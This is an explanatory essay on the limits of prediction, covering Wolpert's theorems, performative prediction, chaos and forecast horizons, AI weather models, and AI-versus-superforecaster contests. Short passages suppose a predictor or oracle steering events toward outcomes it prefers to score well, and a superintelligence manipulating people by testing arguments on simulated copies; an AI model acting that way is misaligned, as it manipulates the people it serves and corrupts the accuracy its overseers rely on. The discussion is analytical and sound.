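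Dorst argues in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that ignorance of the past cannot be the whole explanation. The predictor might guess the missing facts and happen to be right. It would then be calculating correctly from true laws and a true description of the past, and the device would still make its prediction false. Dorst also describes a universe like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by simple rules. If the grid had clearly marked edges, a predictor could apparently explore all of it and learn its complete state.

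Dorst instead places the error in the predictor's knowledge of the laws. On the Humean view, laws of nature summarise everything that ever happens but do not make it happen. Dorst compares them to a melody, which consists of its notes and does not produce them. The lamp's behaviour at noon is one of the events the laws summarise, so if the predictor calculated correctly from the true past and still got the lamp wrong, its supposed laws were not a correct summary.

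Dorst contrasts this with the view that laws already exist and govern events. On that view, the laws would be like a stone tablet on which God had written the whole future in plain English. If a reader announced the tablet's entry for the lamp, she must have misread it, however carefully she checked, and nobody could explain why.

Dorst admits that the Humean solution works only if the future does not yet exist, since otherwise the complete summary would already be settled when the predictor makes its announcement. The solution may also be unnecessary, because Dorst accepts that a correct announcement is logically impossible and that there may be nothing more to explain. The example of the predictor with the slip of paper suggests a simpler answer. That predictor can calculate the whole sequence correctly, including its own false announcement, but if it must announce whatever it calculates,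 there is no consistent result for it to reach. This disagreement doesn't affect the comparison of minds, because on every account even the best predictor in the universe makes a false announcement about the lamp.

### Wolpert's theorems

Somebody has to build the lamp, but the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved that a predictor inside the universe must fail on some question even if nobody builds such a lamp. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) describes any predictor as an "inference device" with a set-up and a conclusion. The set-up includes the question, data and program that people give it, and the conclusion is its final yes or no.

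A device infers a quantity if, for every value the quantity might have, the device has a set-up that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" The answer must be correct in every possible history of the universe that contains that set-up. To infer whether the sky will be clear or cloudy at noon, for example, a device needs one set-up that always answers "Will it be cloudy?" correctly and another that always answers "Will it be clear?" correctly.

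Wolpert's first "Laplace's demon" theorem holds that for every device there is something it cannot infer. In the proof, the quantity to be inferred is the device's own conclusion, so the device must correctly answer the question "Will your conclusion be no?" The answer yes is wrong because the device did not conclude no, and the answer no is wrong because it did.

Wolpert turns this apparent trick with words into a question about the physical future. Suppose a computer must display yes or no at 11 a.m. The laws of physics determine what each possible state of the universe with "yes" on the screen at that time will become by noon. We can call the set of these noon states H. The computer is then asked whether the universe will be outside H at noon. If it displays yes, it is wrong, because the universe will be inside H. If it displays no, it is also wrong, because in classical physics two different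 states never develop into the same one, so the universe will be outside H.

The computer fails because its answer is part of the universe it was asked about, even if nobody reads the screen and no machine reacts to it. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert stresses that the proof assumes little. It holds in a finite, classical universe without chaos, where small differences in the starting state don't grow. It also holds for a device with more computing power than any possible computer, or one that can send signals faster than light. The computer would still fail if someone typed the correct answer into its program. Adding a second device to handle the questions the first can't answer would not help either, because the pair would count as one larger device with its own unanswerable question.

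The theorem rules out only perfect prediction. It allows a device that fails on one question in a trillion, or one that fails only on questions about H, which hardly anyone needs answered. Wolpert also proves that any single quantity can be inferred by some possible device. As in Putnam's argument about computable predictors, every predictor fails on some question that another possible predictor could answer.

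Wolpert's second theorem concerns two devices that try to predict each other. Suppose Alice and Bob must each answer yes or no at the same moment. Bob's question is whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice's is whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if their answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they differ, so one of them must be wrong. Wolpert proves that two devices cannot both infer each other if every set-up of one is possible with every set-up of the other.

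This limit, too, depends on a demand for certainty. The table shows what happens with each pair of questions.

| Bob must say whether Alice will answer | Alice must say whether Bob will answer | How many can be right |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both |
| yes | no | only one |
| no | yes | only one |
| no | no | both |

If the conflicting pairs rarely come up, Alice and Bob can both be right almost every time. But if two separate coin tosses choose the questions, half the pairs will conflict, and Alice and Bob cannot both be more than 75% accurate. If Bob is always right, Alice can do no better than guess. Wolpert's general result for independent set-ups has the same consequence. The first theorem allows any accuracy short of perfection, but two predictors questioned independently about each other face a much lower limit.

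Wolpert also defines a more powerful kind of inference, by analogy with a computer that can run any other computer's programs. One device strongly infers another if it can put the other into any set-up and still correctly answer either question about what that other device will conclude ("Will it conclude yes?" or "Will it conclude no?"). No two devices can strongly infer each other. Each would need at least two set-ups for every one of the other's, one for each question, and so at least twice as many in total. That is impossible if the numbers are finite, and Wolpert's theorem covers the infinite case too. A universe might contain one device that strongly infers all the others, but Wolpert writes that "no universe can contain more than one strong inference device".

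### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economists could not reliably forecast the economy, because people would act on any authoritative forecast and their actions would make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction and look for a forecast that will be true after she publishes it (described in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

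An election gives a simple example. Polls can draw voters towards the leading party, which political scientists call the bandwagon effect, or towards the trailing one, which they call the underdog effect. According to Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, researchers disagree about how strong the two effects are. Suppose that the underdog effect dominates, and that if a pollster publishes a forecast of p for a candidate, the candidate's share of the vote will be 0.7 − 0.4p. A forecast of 70% then leads to a share of 42%, and a forecast of 30% leads to 58%. Both are badly wrong. To find a forecast that comes true, the pollster solves

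p = 0.7 − 0.4p, so 1.4p = 0.7 and p = 0.5.

If she publishes 50%, the candidate will get 50%.

Such a forecast exists whenever the result changes without jumps as the forecast changes. In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks every forecast that comes true. Plotting the result for each forecast gives an unbroken line from the left side of the square to the right, which must touch this diagonal. The lamp is different because it allows only two announcements. Announcing "off" gives a point above the diagonal and announcing "on" gives a point below it, with no line joining them.

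Letting the predictor announce probabilities does not solve the problem if a small change in the announced probability can still switch the lamp on or off. Suppose the electrician replaces the buttons with a dial, and the lamp comes on if the announced probability that it will be on is below 50%, and stays off otherwise. The predictor then never gives the actual outcome a probability above 50%, so its log loss is at least one bit every day, just as a computable predictor's is on the sequence Putnam constructs against it.

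The forecaster can at least be calibrated. If it chooses at random between 49.9% and 50.1%, the lamp will be on about half the time, which matches the forecasts to the nearest percentage point. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however outcomes respond to them, even if the response is discontinuous. But he also shows that such predictions can be useless because they may explain none of the variation in outcomes. The lamp forecasts match how often the lamp is on overall, but they are nearly the same on the days it is on as on the days it is off.

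### Learning to be right, or making oneself right

The pollster could solve her equation because she knew how voters would respond. Usually nobody knows this, so developers of prediction systems retrain their models on new data instead. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a model's own predictions have influenced that data. For example, a video service that expects a viewer to like a video will display it prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road may send enough drivers there to fill it.

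They call a model performatively stable if no other available model would do better on the data that result from using it. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and some technical conditions hold. The poll shows why the strength of the response matters. Suppose the pollster first publishes a forecast of 70%, then publishes the previous result before each new election. The results are 42%, 53.2%, 48.7% and 50.5%, and they keep approaching 50%. But if the candidate's share were 1 − p, a pollster who began with 60% would get results that alternate between 40% and 60% forever.

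A more gradual method would succeed even then. If the pollster published the average of all previous results, her forecast would reach 50% at the third election and stay there. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a much more general result of this kind, for any method whose average regret shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate.

However, a stable forecast need not be a good one. Suppose the dial now controls a lamp that comes on with exactly the probability the predictor announces. Every forecast is then perfectly calibrated, but a predictor that always forecasts 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, while one that always forecasts 100% has a perfect score of 0. The second scores better because its forecast makes the lamp easier to predict, without it having learned anything more about the lamp. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which lowers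 a model's error by fitting the world as it is, from steering, which lowers the error by changing the world into one the model can predict more easily.

Self-fulfilling predictions weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that good predictors will tend to agree. If depositors believe whatever a famous forecaster says about a shaky bank, she will be right whether she says it will fail or survive. Two equally skilled forecasters could give opposite answers, and either answer would be correct if published. Because both predictions would be accurate, the choice between them depends on what the forecaster wants or how she happened to be trained. Scoring a system only on its accuracy may therefore reward it for influencing events.

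If we ask an oracle what answer it is about to display, every answer it gives is true, so it can choose the one whose effects it prefers. Ismael argues that ordinary decisions work in much the same way. When a person decides whether to go for a walk, her decision is evidence about what she will do, but she creates that evidence by deciding and doesn't have to discover it first. On this view, a mind that is part of the world cannot finish predicting its own future until it has decided what to do.

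### Minds that predict each other

Prediction becomes even harder when the other side is also predicting. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), the game theorists Foster and Young considered players who choose the best action given their predictions, but who don't know what their opponents stand to gain or lose. Each player predicts her opponent's next move and acts on that prediction. Her opponent sees what she did, learns from it and may change his plans, which makes her prediction wrong.

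Foster and Young proved that in some games perfectly rational players can never learn to predict each other from their actions alone, whatever learning method they use. For a positive fraction of the time, the probability that one player assigns to an action differs substantially from its real probability. This result limits prediction more severely than Wolpert's first theorem, because it rules out even approximate success. But it applies only to certain games, and only while the players are uncertain about each other's aims.

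Players might do better if they could reason their way to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only her own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has one. However, *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) shows that no adjustment process that meets a few minimal conditions leads players to equilibrium in every game. Knowing a game's equilibria is therefore not enough to predict how its players will end up behaving.

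Rationalist researchers have worked on this problem themselves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that two rock-paper-scissors players who want to win, and who can predict each other better than chance, create a version of the liar paradox. If each tries to predict the other by simulating her, each simulation contains another, without end. Each player must also start by giving the other's actual strategy a probability above zero, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange because each player's strategy depends on her beliefs about the other's strategy.

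One answer uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which programs can query about the probable output of programs, including those that query the same oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) considers a program that queries whether it will probably output 1 and then does the opposite. This is the same problem as the lamp, except that the oracle may answer at random. If it answers yes half the time and no otherwise, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer contradicts the true probability.

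*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles to construct a large class of strategies in which every player has a grain of truth about the others. When the players don't know the game, they choose a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and act for a while as if it were true, so they are not the perfect optimisers that Foster and Young assumed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the idea to whole universes, with a version of Solomonoff's predictor whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

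Nobody can run these constructions exactly. A computer can approximate the oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but it can't tell when they have settled. The constructions still show that minds can hold consistent beliefs about other minds like themselves, provided they assign probabilities and make some of their choices at random.

Randomness can also protect a weak player from a strong one. If a player rolls a die to choose rock, paper or scissors, even a superintelligence that could not foresee the roll would have only a one-in-three chance of guessing the move. Choosing at random does no harm in rock-paper-scissors because all three moves are equally good, but it would be disastrous in chess, where most random moves are mistakes.

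## How far ahead can any predictor see?

A storm doesn't respond to forecasts, so forecasting one raises none of the paradoxes about lamps and elections. Still, nobody can say where storms will be a year from now, because weather is chaotic, which means that small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Chaos can occur without randomness or an opponent. Even a forecaster who knows the laws perfectly can't predict that far ahead, because she never knows the starting state perfectly.

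### Losing a digit at every step

A simple rule takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by ten and drops whatever stands before the decimal point. Starting from 0.731642…, it gives 0.31642… and then 0.1642…. The starting number exactly determines every later one, but someone who has measured it to six decimal places can predict the leading digit for only five steps. From the sixth step on, she has to guess, and she loses 3.3 bits on every digit. No one with only her measurement can reduce this uncertainty. An instrument a thousand times more precise would give her three more digits, and so three more steps.

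The general formula works in the same way. In a chaotic system, a small initial error δ₀ grows on average to about δ₀e^(λt) after a time t. The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, her forecast fails at the time T when δ₀e^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

In the digit example, errors grow tenfold at each step, so λ is ln 10. With δ₀ at one millionth and Δ at 1, the formula gives six steps. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive the same formula in *Predictability* and point out that T depends only very weakly on the initial error, because that error appears inside the logarithm. Extending the forecast from six steps to twelve requires an instrument a million times more precise, and extending it from twelve to twenty-four requires one a trillion times more precise than that.

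The formula describes average growth over long periods, for very small errors. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, warns that errors in a chaotic system need not grow exponentially over every finite stretch of time, though physicists and philosophers often say they do. Her own account of chaos does not mention growth rates. She argues that knowing roughly what state a chaotic system was in long enough ago hardly changes the probability of any event now, so the best forecast is how often that event happens in the long run.

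### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) worked out how far ahead anyone could predict a simplified game of pinball, as part of an investigation by the research group AI Impacts into what chaos implies for superintelligence. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The ball bounces from disk to disk without losing speed.

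Imagine two balls travelling side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at angles that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so they leave in directions at least 2d/R apart. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

2L × d/R = (2 × 5/2) × d = 5d.

Every bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by about five. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or 244 million, which turns the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) into 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the disk in the middle while the other missed it.

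| Initial uncertainty in the ball's position | Bounces until it exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| Width of an atom (0.1 nanometres) | 12 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely buys only about four more bounces, since 5 multiplied by itself four times is 625.

This arithmetic is a proof, given the idealised table. But Heninger is wrong to claim that nobody could, even in principle, place the ball more precisely than an atom's width. He appeals to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity. That limit shrinks as the object gets heavier. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, it is about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. An atom's width is still a sensible practical limit, because the ball and the disks are made of jostling atoms. Even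 with ten million times more precision, a predictor could foresee only ten more bounces, for a total of about 22.

### Why better instruments may stop helping

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses the weather as its classic example of chaos. Weather is harder to predict than pinball because air moves at many scales at once. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) explains that the smallest errors grow at the pace of the smallest eddies. For a wind of 10 metres a second and turbulence a kilometre across, the paper's estimates imply that such errors nearly triple every three milliseconds. If errors kept growing at that rate, nobody could forecast the weather even a minute ahead.

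Errors don't keep growing at this rate. An error in the smallest eddies soon becomes as large as the eddies and can grow no further there. It then spreads to larger eddies, which change more slowly. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* shows that turbulence can therefore be predicted much further ahead than the Lyapunov exponent suggests. A system can be fairly predictable in the respects that people care about even if its details are highly chaotic.

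But the same mechanism may set a limit that no instrument can extend. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in some fluids, two almost identical states will come to differ as much as two random states within a fixed time, however small the initial difference. This contradicts the horizon formula, which implies that a forecaster can always predict further ahead by measuring the initial state ever more precisely.

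A rough calculation shows how such a limit could arise. In turbulence, an eddy half as wide as another turns over in about 63% of the time. Suppose an error takes five days to spread into the largest weather systems from those half their size. Then the step before that took 3.1 days, the one before that 2.0, and so on. Measuring ever smaller eddies adds ever shorter steps to the forecast, and the infinite sum 5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + … comes to only 13.5 days.

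Nobody has proved that the real atmosphere behaves like this. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model left out processes that matter for estimating the limit. Newer simulations give a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. A 2019 study found that cutting today's measurement errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

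### What AI weather models show

Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that weather simulations become useless after about ten days. AI models have since overtaken the best physics-based ones on most common measures. They learn from about 40 years of past weather and need far less computing power. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers had doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data alone, and that one had estimated it would take 10³⁰ years of records. This is a reason to be cautious about claimed limits on prediction that rest on theoretical estimates. However, the length of time over which forecasts are useful has changed much less. The AI models tested in that paper made useful forecasts of large weather patterns for about nine days.

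Vonich and Hakim got much further by using hindsight. They used the weather that actually followed to adjust the starting conditions for GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the atmosphere is probably at least that predictable at large scales.

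Finding the right starting state afterwards is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the digit example, someone who chooses the starting number in hindsight can match any sequence of digits, including one produced by rolling dice. Vonich and Hakim had less freedom with GraphCast, since the inputs they could adjust amounted to only 1.6% of the numbers the forecast had to match. But some of their adjustments evidently corrected faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the weather data. When they gave the same adjusted starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They also say nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in time to make a real forecast.

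A very small change to the starting conditions of a detailed physics-based model produces a difference in the forecast that grows explosively at first. Most AI models don't reproduce this growth, which is another reason for caution. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found the same failure in four recent AI models that produce probabilistic forecasts. Vonich and Hakim, however, suggest that the AI models may be right, and that small-scale errors have little effect on large weather systems.

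Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast movements of the air. They tested the explanation on a simplified artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced records of the slow variables had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on complete data had one, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times worse. A network that isn't given the fast variables can learn their average influence without having to track errors in them.

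So a forecaster can sometimes see further by ignoring detail, which no one would expect from the horizon formula. But if Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, the slow growth of errors inside an AI model is weak evidence of how fast they grow in the atmosphere. The real limit could be two weeks or well over a month. No one has yet shown skill beyond two weeks with single forecasts made in advance, although averages over many forecasts have shown some skill out to about 23 days.

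### Are people unpredictable in principle?

Heninger and Johnson's most ambitious claim is that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible for any mind to predict. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects the evidence, which is strongest for small parts of nervous systems. Experimenters have found chaotic firing in single neurons of sea slugs and in connected neurons of guinea pigs. A retina exposed to a slowly flashing light responds the same way to every flash. Above 9 flashes per second, its response repeats only every two flashes. Above 12, it repeats every four, and above 15 it becomes chaotic.

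Experiments have found chaos in neurons, but the evidence for chaos in the whole brain is much weaker. Recordings from electrodes on the scalp show clear chaos during epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. For the random motion of atoms to make behaviour unpredictable, chaos in proteins would have to magnify it, chaos in neurons would have to magnify the result, and so on up to a decision. If the fluctuations average out at any level, they won't affect the decision. This chain from atoms to decisions is a conjecture. AI Impacts acknowledges that the complete chain is hard to demonstrate, but then concludes flatly that completely predicting a human brain is impossible.

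AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) goes further, claiming that even the best physically possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within a second. The figures it relies on don't establish this, because they give only the time in which an error doubles, which is 0.3 to 0.5 seconds during a seizure. The prediction horizon is that time multiplied by the number of doublings before the error is too large for the forecast to be useful. With a doubling time of 0.4 seconds and a measurement accurate to one part in a million, the horizon would be about eight seconds. As the weather shows, what people care about may also stay predictable long after the details have diverged.

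Brains, unlike storms, also regulate themselves. In The Transmitter's essay *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather*, the neuroscientist Kanaka Rajan says that neural circuits reduce their own chaos when they attend to something in the outside world. Modelling described in RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) suggests that chaos could even help brains calculate probabilities.

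AI Impacts infers that people may be harder to manipulate than some rationalists fear, because chaos might prevent a superintelligence from simulating someone exactly and trying thousands of arguments on the copy to find one that works. But human swindlers have never needed a simulation. A swindler who writes to a million people only needs to know roughly what fraction will pay, not which people.

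### Averages can outlast the details

The swindler relies on long-run statistics, which often stay predictable when particular events do not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will probably be warmer than January. In the digit example, almost every starting number produces each digit a tenth of the time in the long run. Heninger and Johnson accept this and think that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that humans have missed.

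AI Impacts adds that statistical forecasts of chaotic systems can fail too. Some chaotic systems can settle into any of several quite different patterns of behaviour, depending on tiny differences at the start. In others the averages drift unpredictably, so a forecaster who had measured how often something happened in the past would have the wrong frequencies for the future. Whether societies and economies behave like this matters a great deal for long-range forecasting, but AI Impacts does not claim to know.

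### Correcting instead of foreseeing

Heninger notes that professional pinball players hardly ever need to predict twelve bounces. They catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They score well by keeping the ball away from where they couldn't predict its path. He also writes that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, but his pinball example shows that a player can do without most predictions if she can choose which ones she will need.

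Feedback can work even inside the chaotic region. Suppose a machine could watch the ball and nudge it back on course after every second bounce. An error would grow only 25-fold between nudges, so a machine of ordinary speed could keep the ball within 2 cm of its course indefinitely by placing it to within 0.8 mm each time. Without the nudges, staying within 2 cm for twelve bounces would require an aim more accurate than the width of an atom, which is impossible.

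According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires acting before the errors have grown too large and being able to push on whatever the chaos is amplifying. A robot arm can do that to a ball. If the errors in a brain began with single molecules, a controller would have to reach those molecules, unless their effects averaged out. Other systems are much easier to control. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end. It swings chaotically, but vibrating it fast enough makes it stand upright, and this requires no forecast of its swings.

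Sensitivity also means that small pushes have large effects, but no one can choose those effects without precise knowledge of the system. Moving the pinball by an atom's width at launch changes where it will be twelve bounces later. To choose where it will be, a player would have to know the ball's original path just as precisely.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann hoped that computers would make it possible to control the weather as well as forecast it. In 1947 an American team dropped 80 kilograms of dry ice on a hurricane that forecasters expected to stay at sea. The storm turned 130 degrees and struck Georgia. Nobody knew beforehand what the ice would do, and one storm was not enough to establish whether it had caused the turn. A later American project tried for decades to weaken hurricanes and never succeeded. AI Impacts expects that, even with better models, anyone controlling the weather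 would have to adjust their interventions daily as new errors grew.

### How much room the ceiling leaves

AI Impacts compares three games. Humans already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not do better. Machines now play chess far better than the best humans. Not even a superintelligence could predict a long run of pinball bounces, though Heninger allows that one with better cameras might predict eight bounces better than we can.

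*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much. If chaotic systems are common and plans need predictions, humans should not be able to plan successfully either, yet they do. A critic of the rationalists therefore has to show that humans have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, and chaos theory doesn't show that. Chaos theory does prove that some forecasts have a limit for any mind without perfect measurements, and that returns fall as a forecaster approaches it. On Heninger's table, someone who can measure to a millimetre sees two bounces ahead, and measuring a thousand times more precisely lets her see seven. For someone who already sees twelve, the same improvement, if she can achieve it at all, extends her horizon by only a third.

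## How much better than today's best forecasters could a forecaster be?

Pinball and the weather follow known equations, which let researchers estimate how far ahead anyone could predict them. Nobody has equations like that for elections, wars or share prices, so the evidence about them comes mostly from forecasting contests. In 2026, AI systems matched or nearly matched the best human forecasters. AI should level off soon after catching up if those humans were already close to the limit of what anyone could foresee, but should keep improving if they were far below it.

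### How the contests work

A fair test uses questions that nobody can answer yet. Testing a model on past events is faster, but the outcomes may be in its training data or turn up in a web search. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a survey by the forecasting website Metaculus, cites evidence that models can't reliably ignore information they already have. Metaculus therefore distrusts several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts.

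The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench, which asks AI systems 500 new questions in each round. Software generates half of them from public records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The other half come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. A contract that costs 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. The institute compares the AI systems' forecasts with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters.

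In Metaculus's contest for the spring of 2026, 173 automated forecasters, or bots, answered 297 questions, including how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers so that the bots couldn't copy them. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus compared the professionals' median forecast with the median of the ten best bots, which it had picked by their results on the other questions.

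The teams' scores are based on the log score. On a yes-or-no question, one team's lead over another is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. If one team gave that outcome 61% and the other 50%, the first team leads by 100 × ln(0.61/0.50), or about 20 points.

Most of the bots are ordinary language models inside a program that directs their research. Cassi AI's system, which leads ForecastBench, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

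### From twenty points to a quarter of a point

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the questions taken from markets, which no AI had done before. The institute had earlier projected parity for November 2026 by extrapolating from its own results, so AI reached it about four months early.

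The Metaculus contests show a more sudden change.

| Contest | Bots' average score against the professionals | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, a lead of 0.26 points. That lead is like giving the outcome 50.13% when the other team gives it 50%. But a high p-value doesn't prove that two teams are equal. This one implies a margin of error of about six points, so the professionals could be that much better or worse than the bots.

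The professionals had a larger advantage over the bots individually than as a team. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. However, individual rankings depend more on luck.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he had changed his mind by August 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) credits the bots' success mainly to the amount of research they can do. For one question, Preseen's bot read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He thinks a model can do a week of his research in half an hour, and that human forecasters often use judgment because they don't have time for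 the analysis.

If he is right, part of the gain comes from gathering facts that anyone with enough time could have found. Gathering them lowers the entropy of a question, as the barometer did for the rain forecaster, without requiring deeper insight into politics. A machine could keep improving this way until it had read all the useful facts, but after that it would need something else to forecast well.

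### Doubts about the human baseline

The institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts for ForecastBench in July 2024. The AI systems of 2026 answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. It warns that comparing the two groups this way becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but in randomised trials, teams that discussed their forecasts did beat individuals. Good Judgment also complains that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little judgment about unusual events.

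A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that it compares a single AI system with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. This favours the humans, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. Metaculus avoids this problem by comparing two teams, and its human forecasts are recent. However, Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* stresses that Metaculus's professionals are a different group from the superforecasters Good Judgment certifies. The July article also cited the professionals' large lead in Metaculus contests, but the spring results, published in September, showed that this lead had almost disappeared.

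### Beating the market

ForecastBench gives every forecaster, human or AI, the recent market price for each market question. A system could therefore do well by repeating the price. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much the forecasters added to the market. Of the 527 entries analysed, including the superforecasters' median, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries. The correction is necessary because, with so many entries, some will look good by luck. If 90 forecasters had no advantage over the market, for example, about two would still appear to beat it in a standard test.

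Only two entries passed the test without the correction: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the analysis, so they are less likely to be lucky finds from a long list. On the 57 settled market questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. Cassi's advantage over the market, on a different set of questions, was slightly larger.

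The test was harder than Dominus's summary suggests. The 442 were scored against the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price they were shown. The summary describes them as doing worse than the older price. In a separate comparison with that older price, about three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard still did no better than somebody who copied it.

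Models also used the market price badly. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price as their forecast.

Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied on market prices. As an example of human superiority, Good Judgment cites the September 2025 rate cut, to which superforecasters gave a probability of 100% while the market was in the low nineties. The cut happened, but under the log score, forecasting 100% instead of 92% gained them only 0.12 bits, and they would have taken an infinite loss if it had not happened. A single success of this kind is weak evidence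 of better judgment.

All this makes ForecastBench a poor test of how well an AI would forecast without human help. The Metaculus results are harder to dismiss as copying, because the bots could not see the professionals' answers.

### "Irreducible error"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They expected this to hold particularly for teams of humans, and especially for teams using "simple automated tools".

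They argued that such events have a high "irreducible error" because the events are partly random, and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". By contrast, they think humans lose at chess because humans calculate too slowly, and they expect few real-world tasks to depend so heavily on speed.

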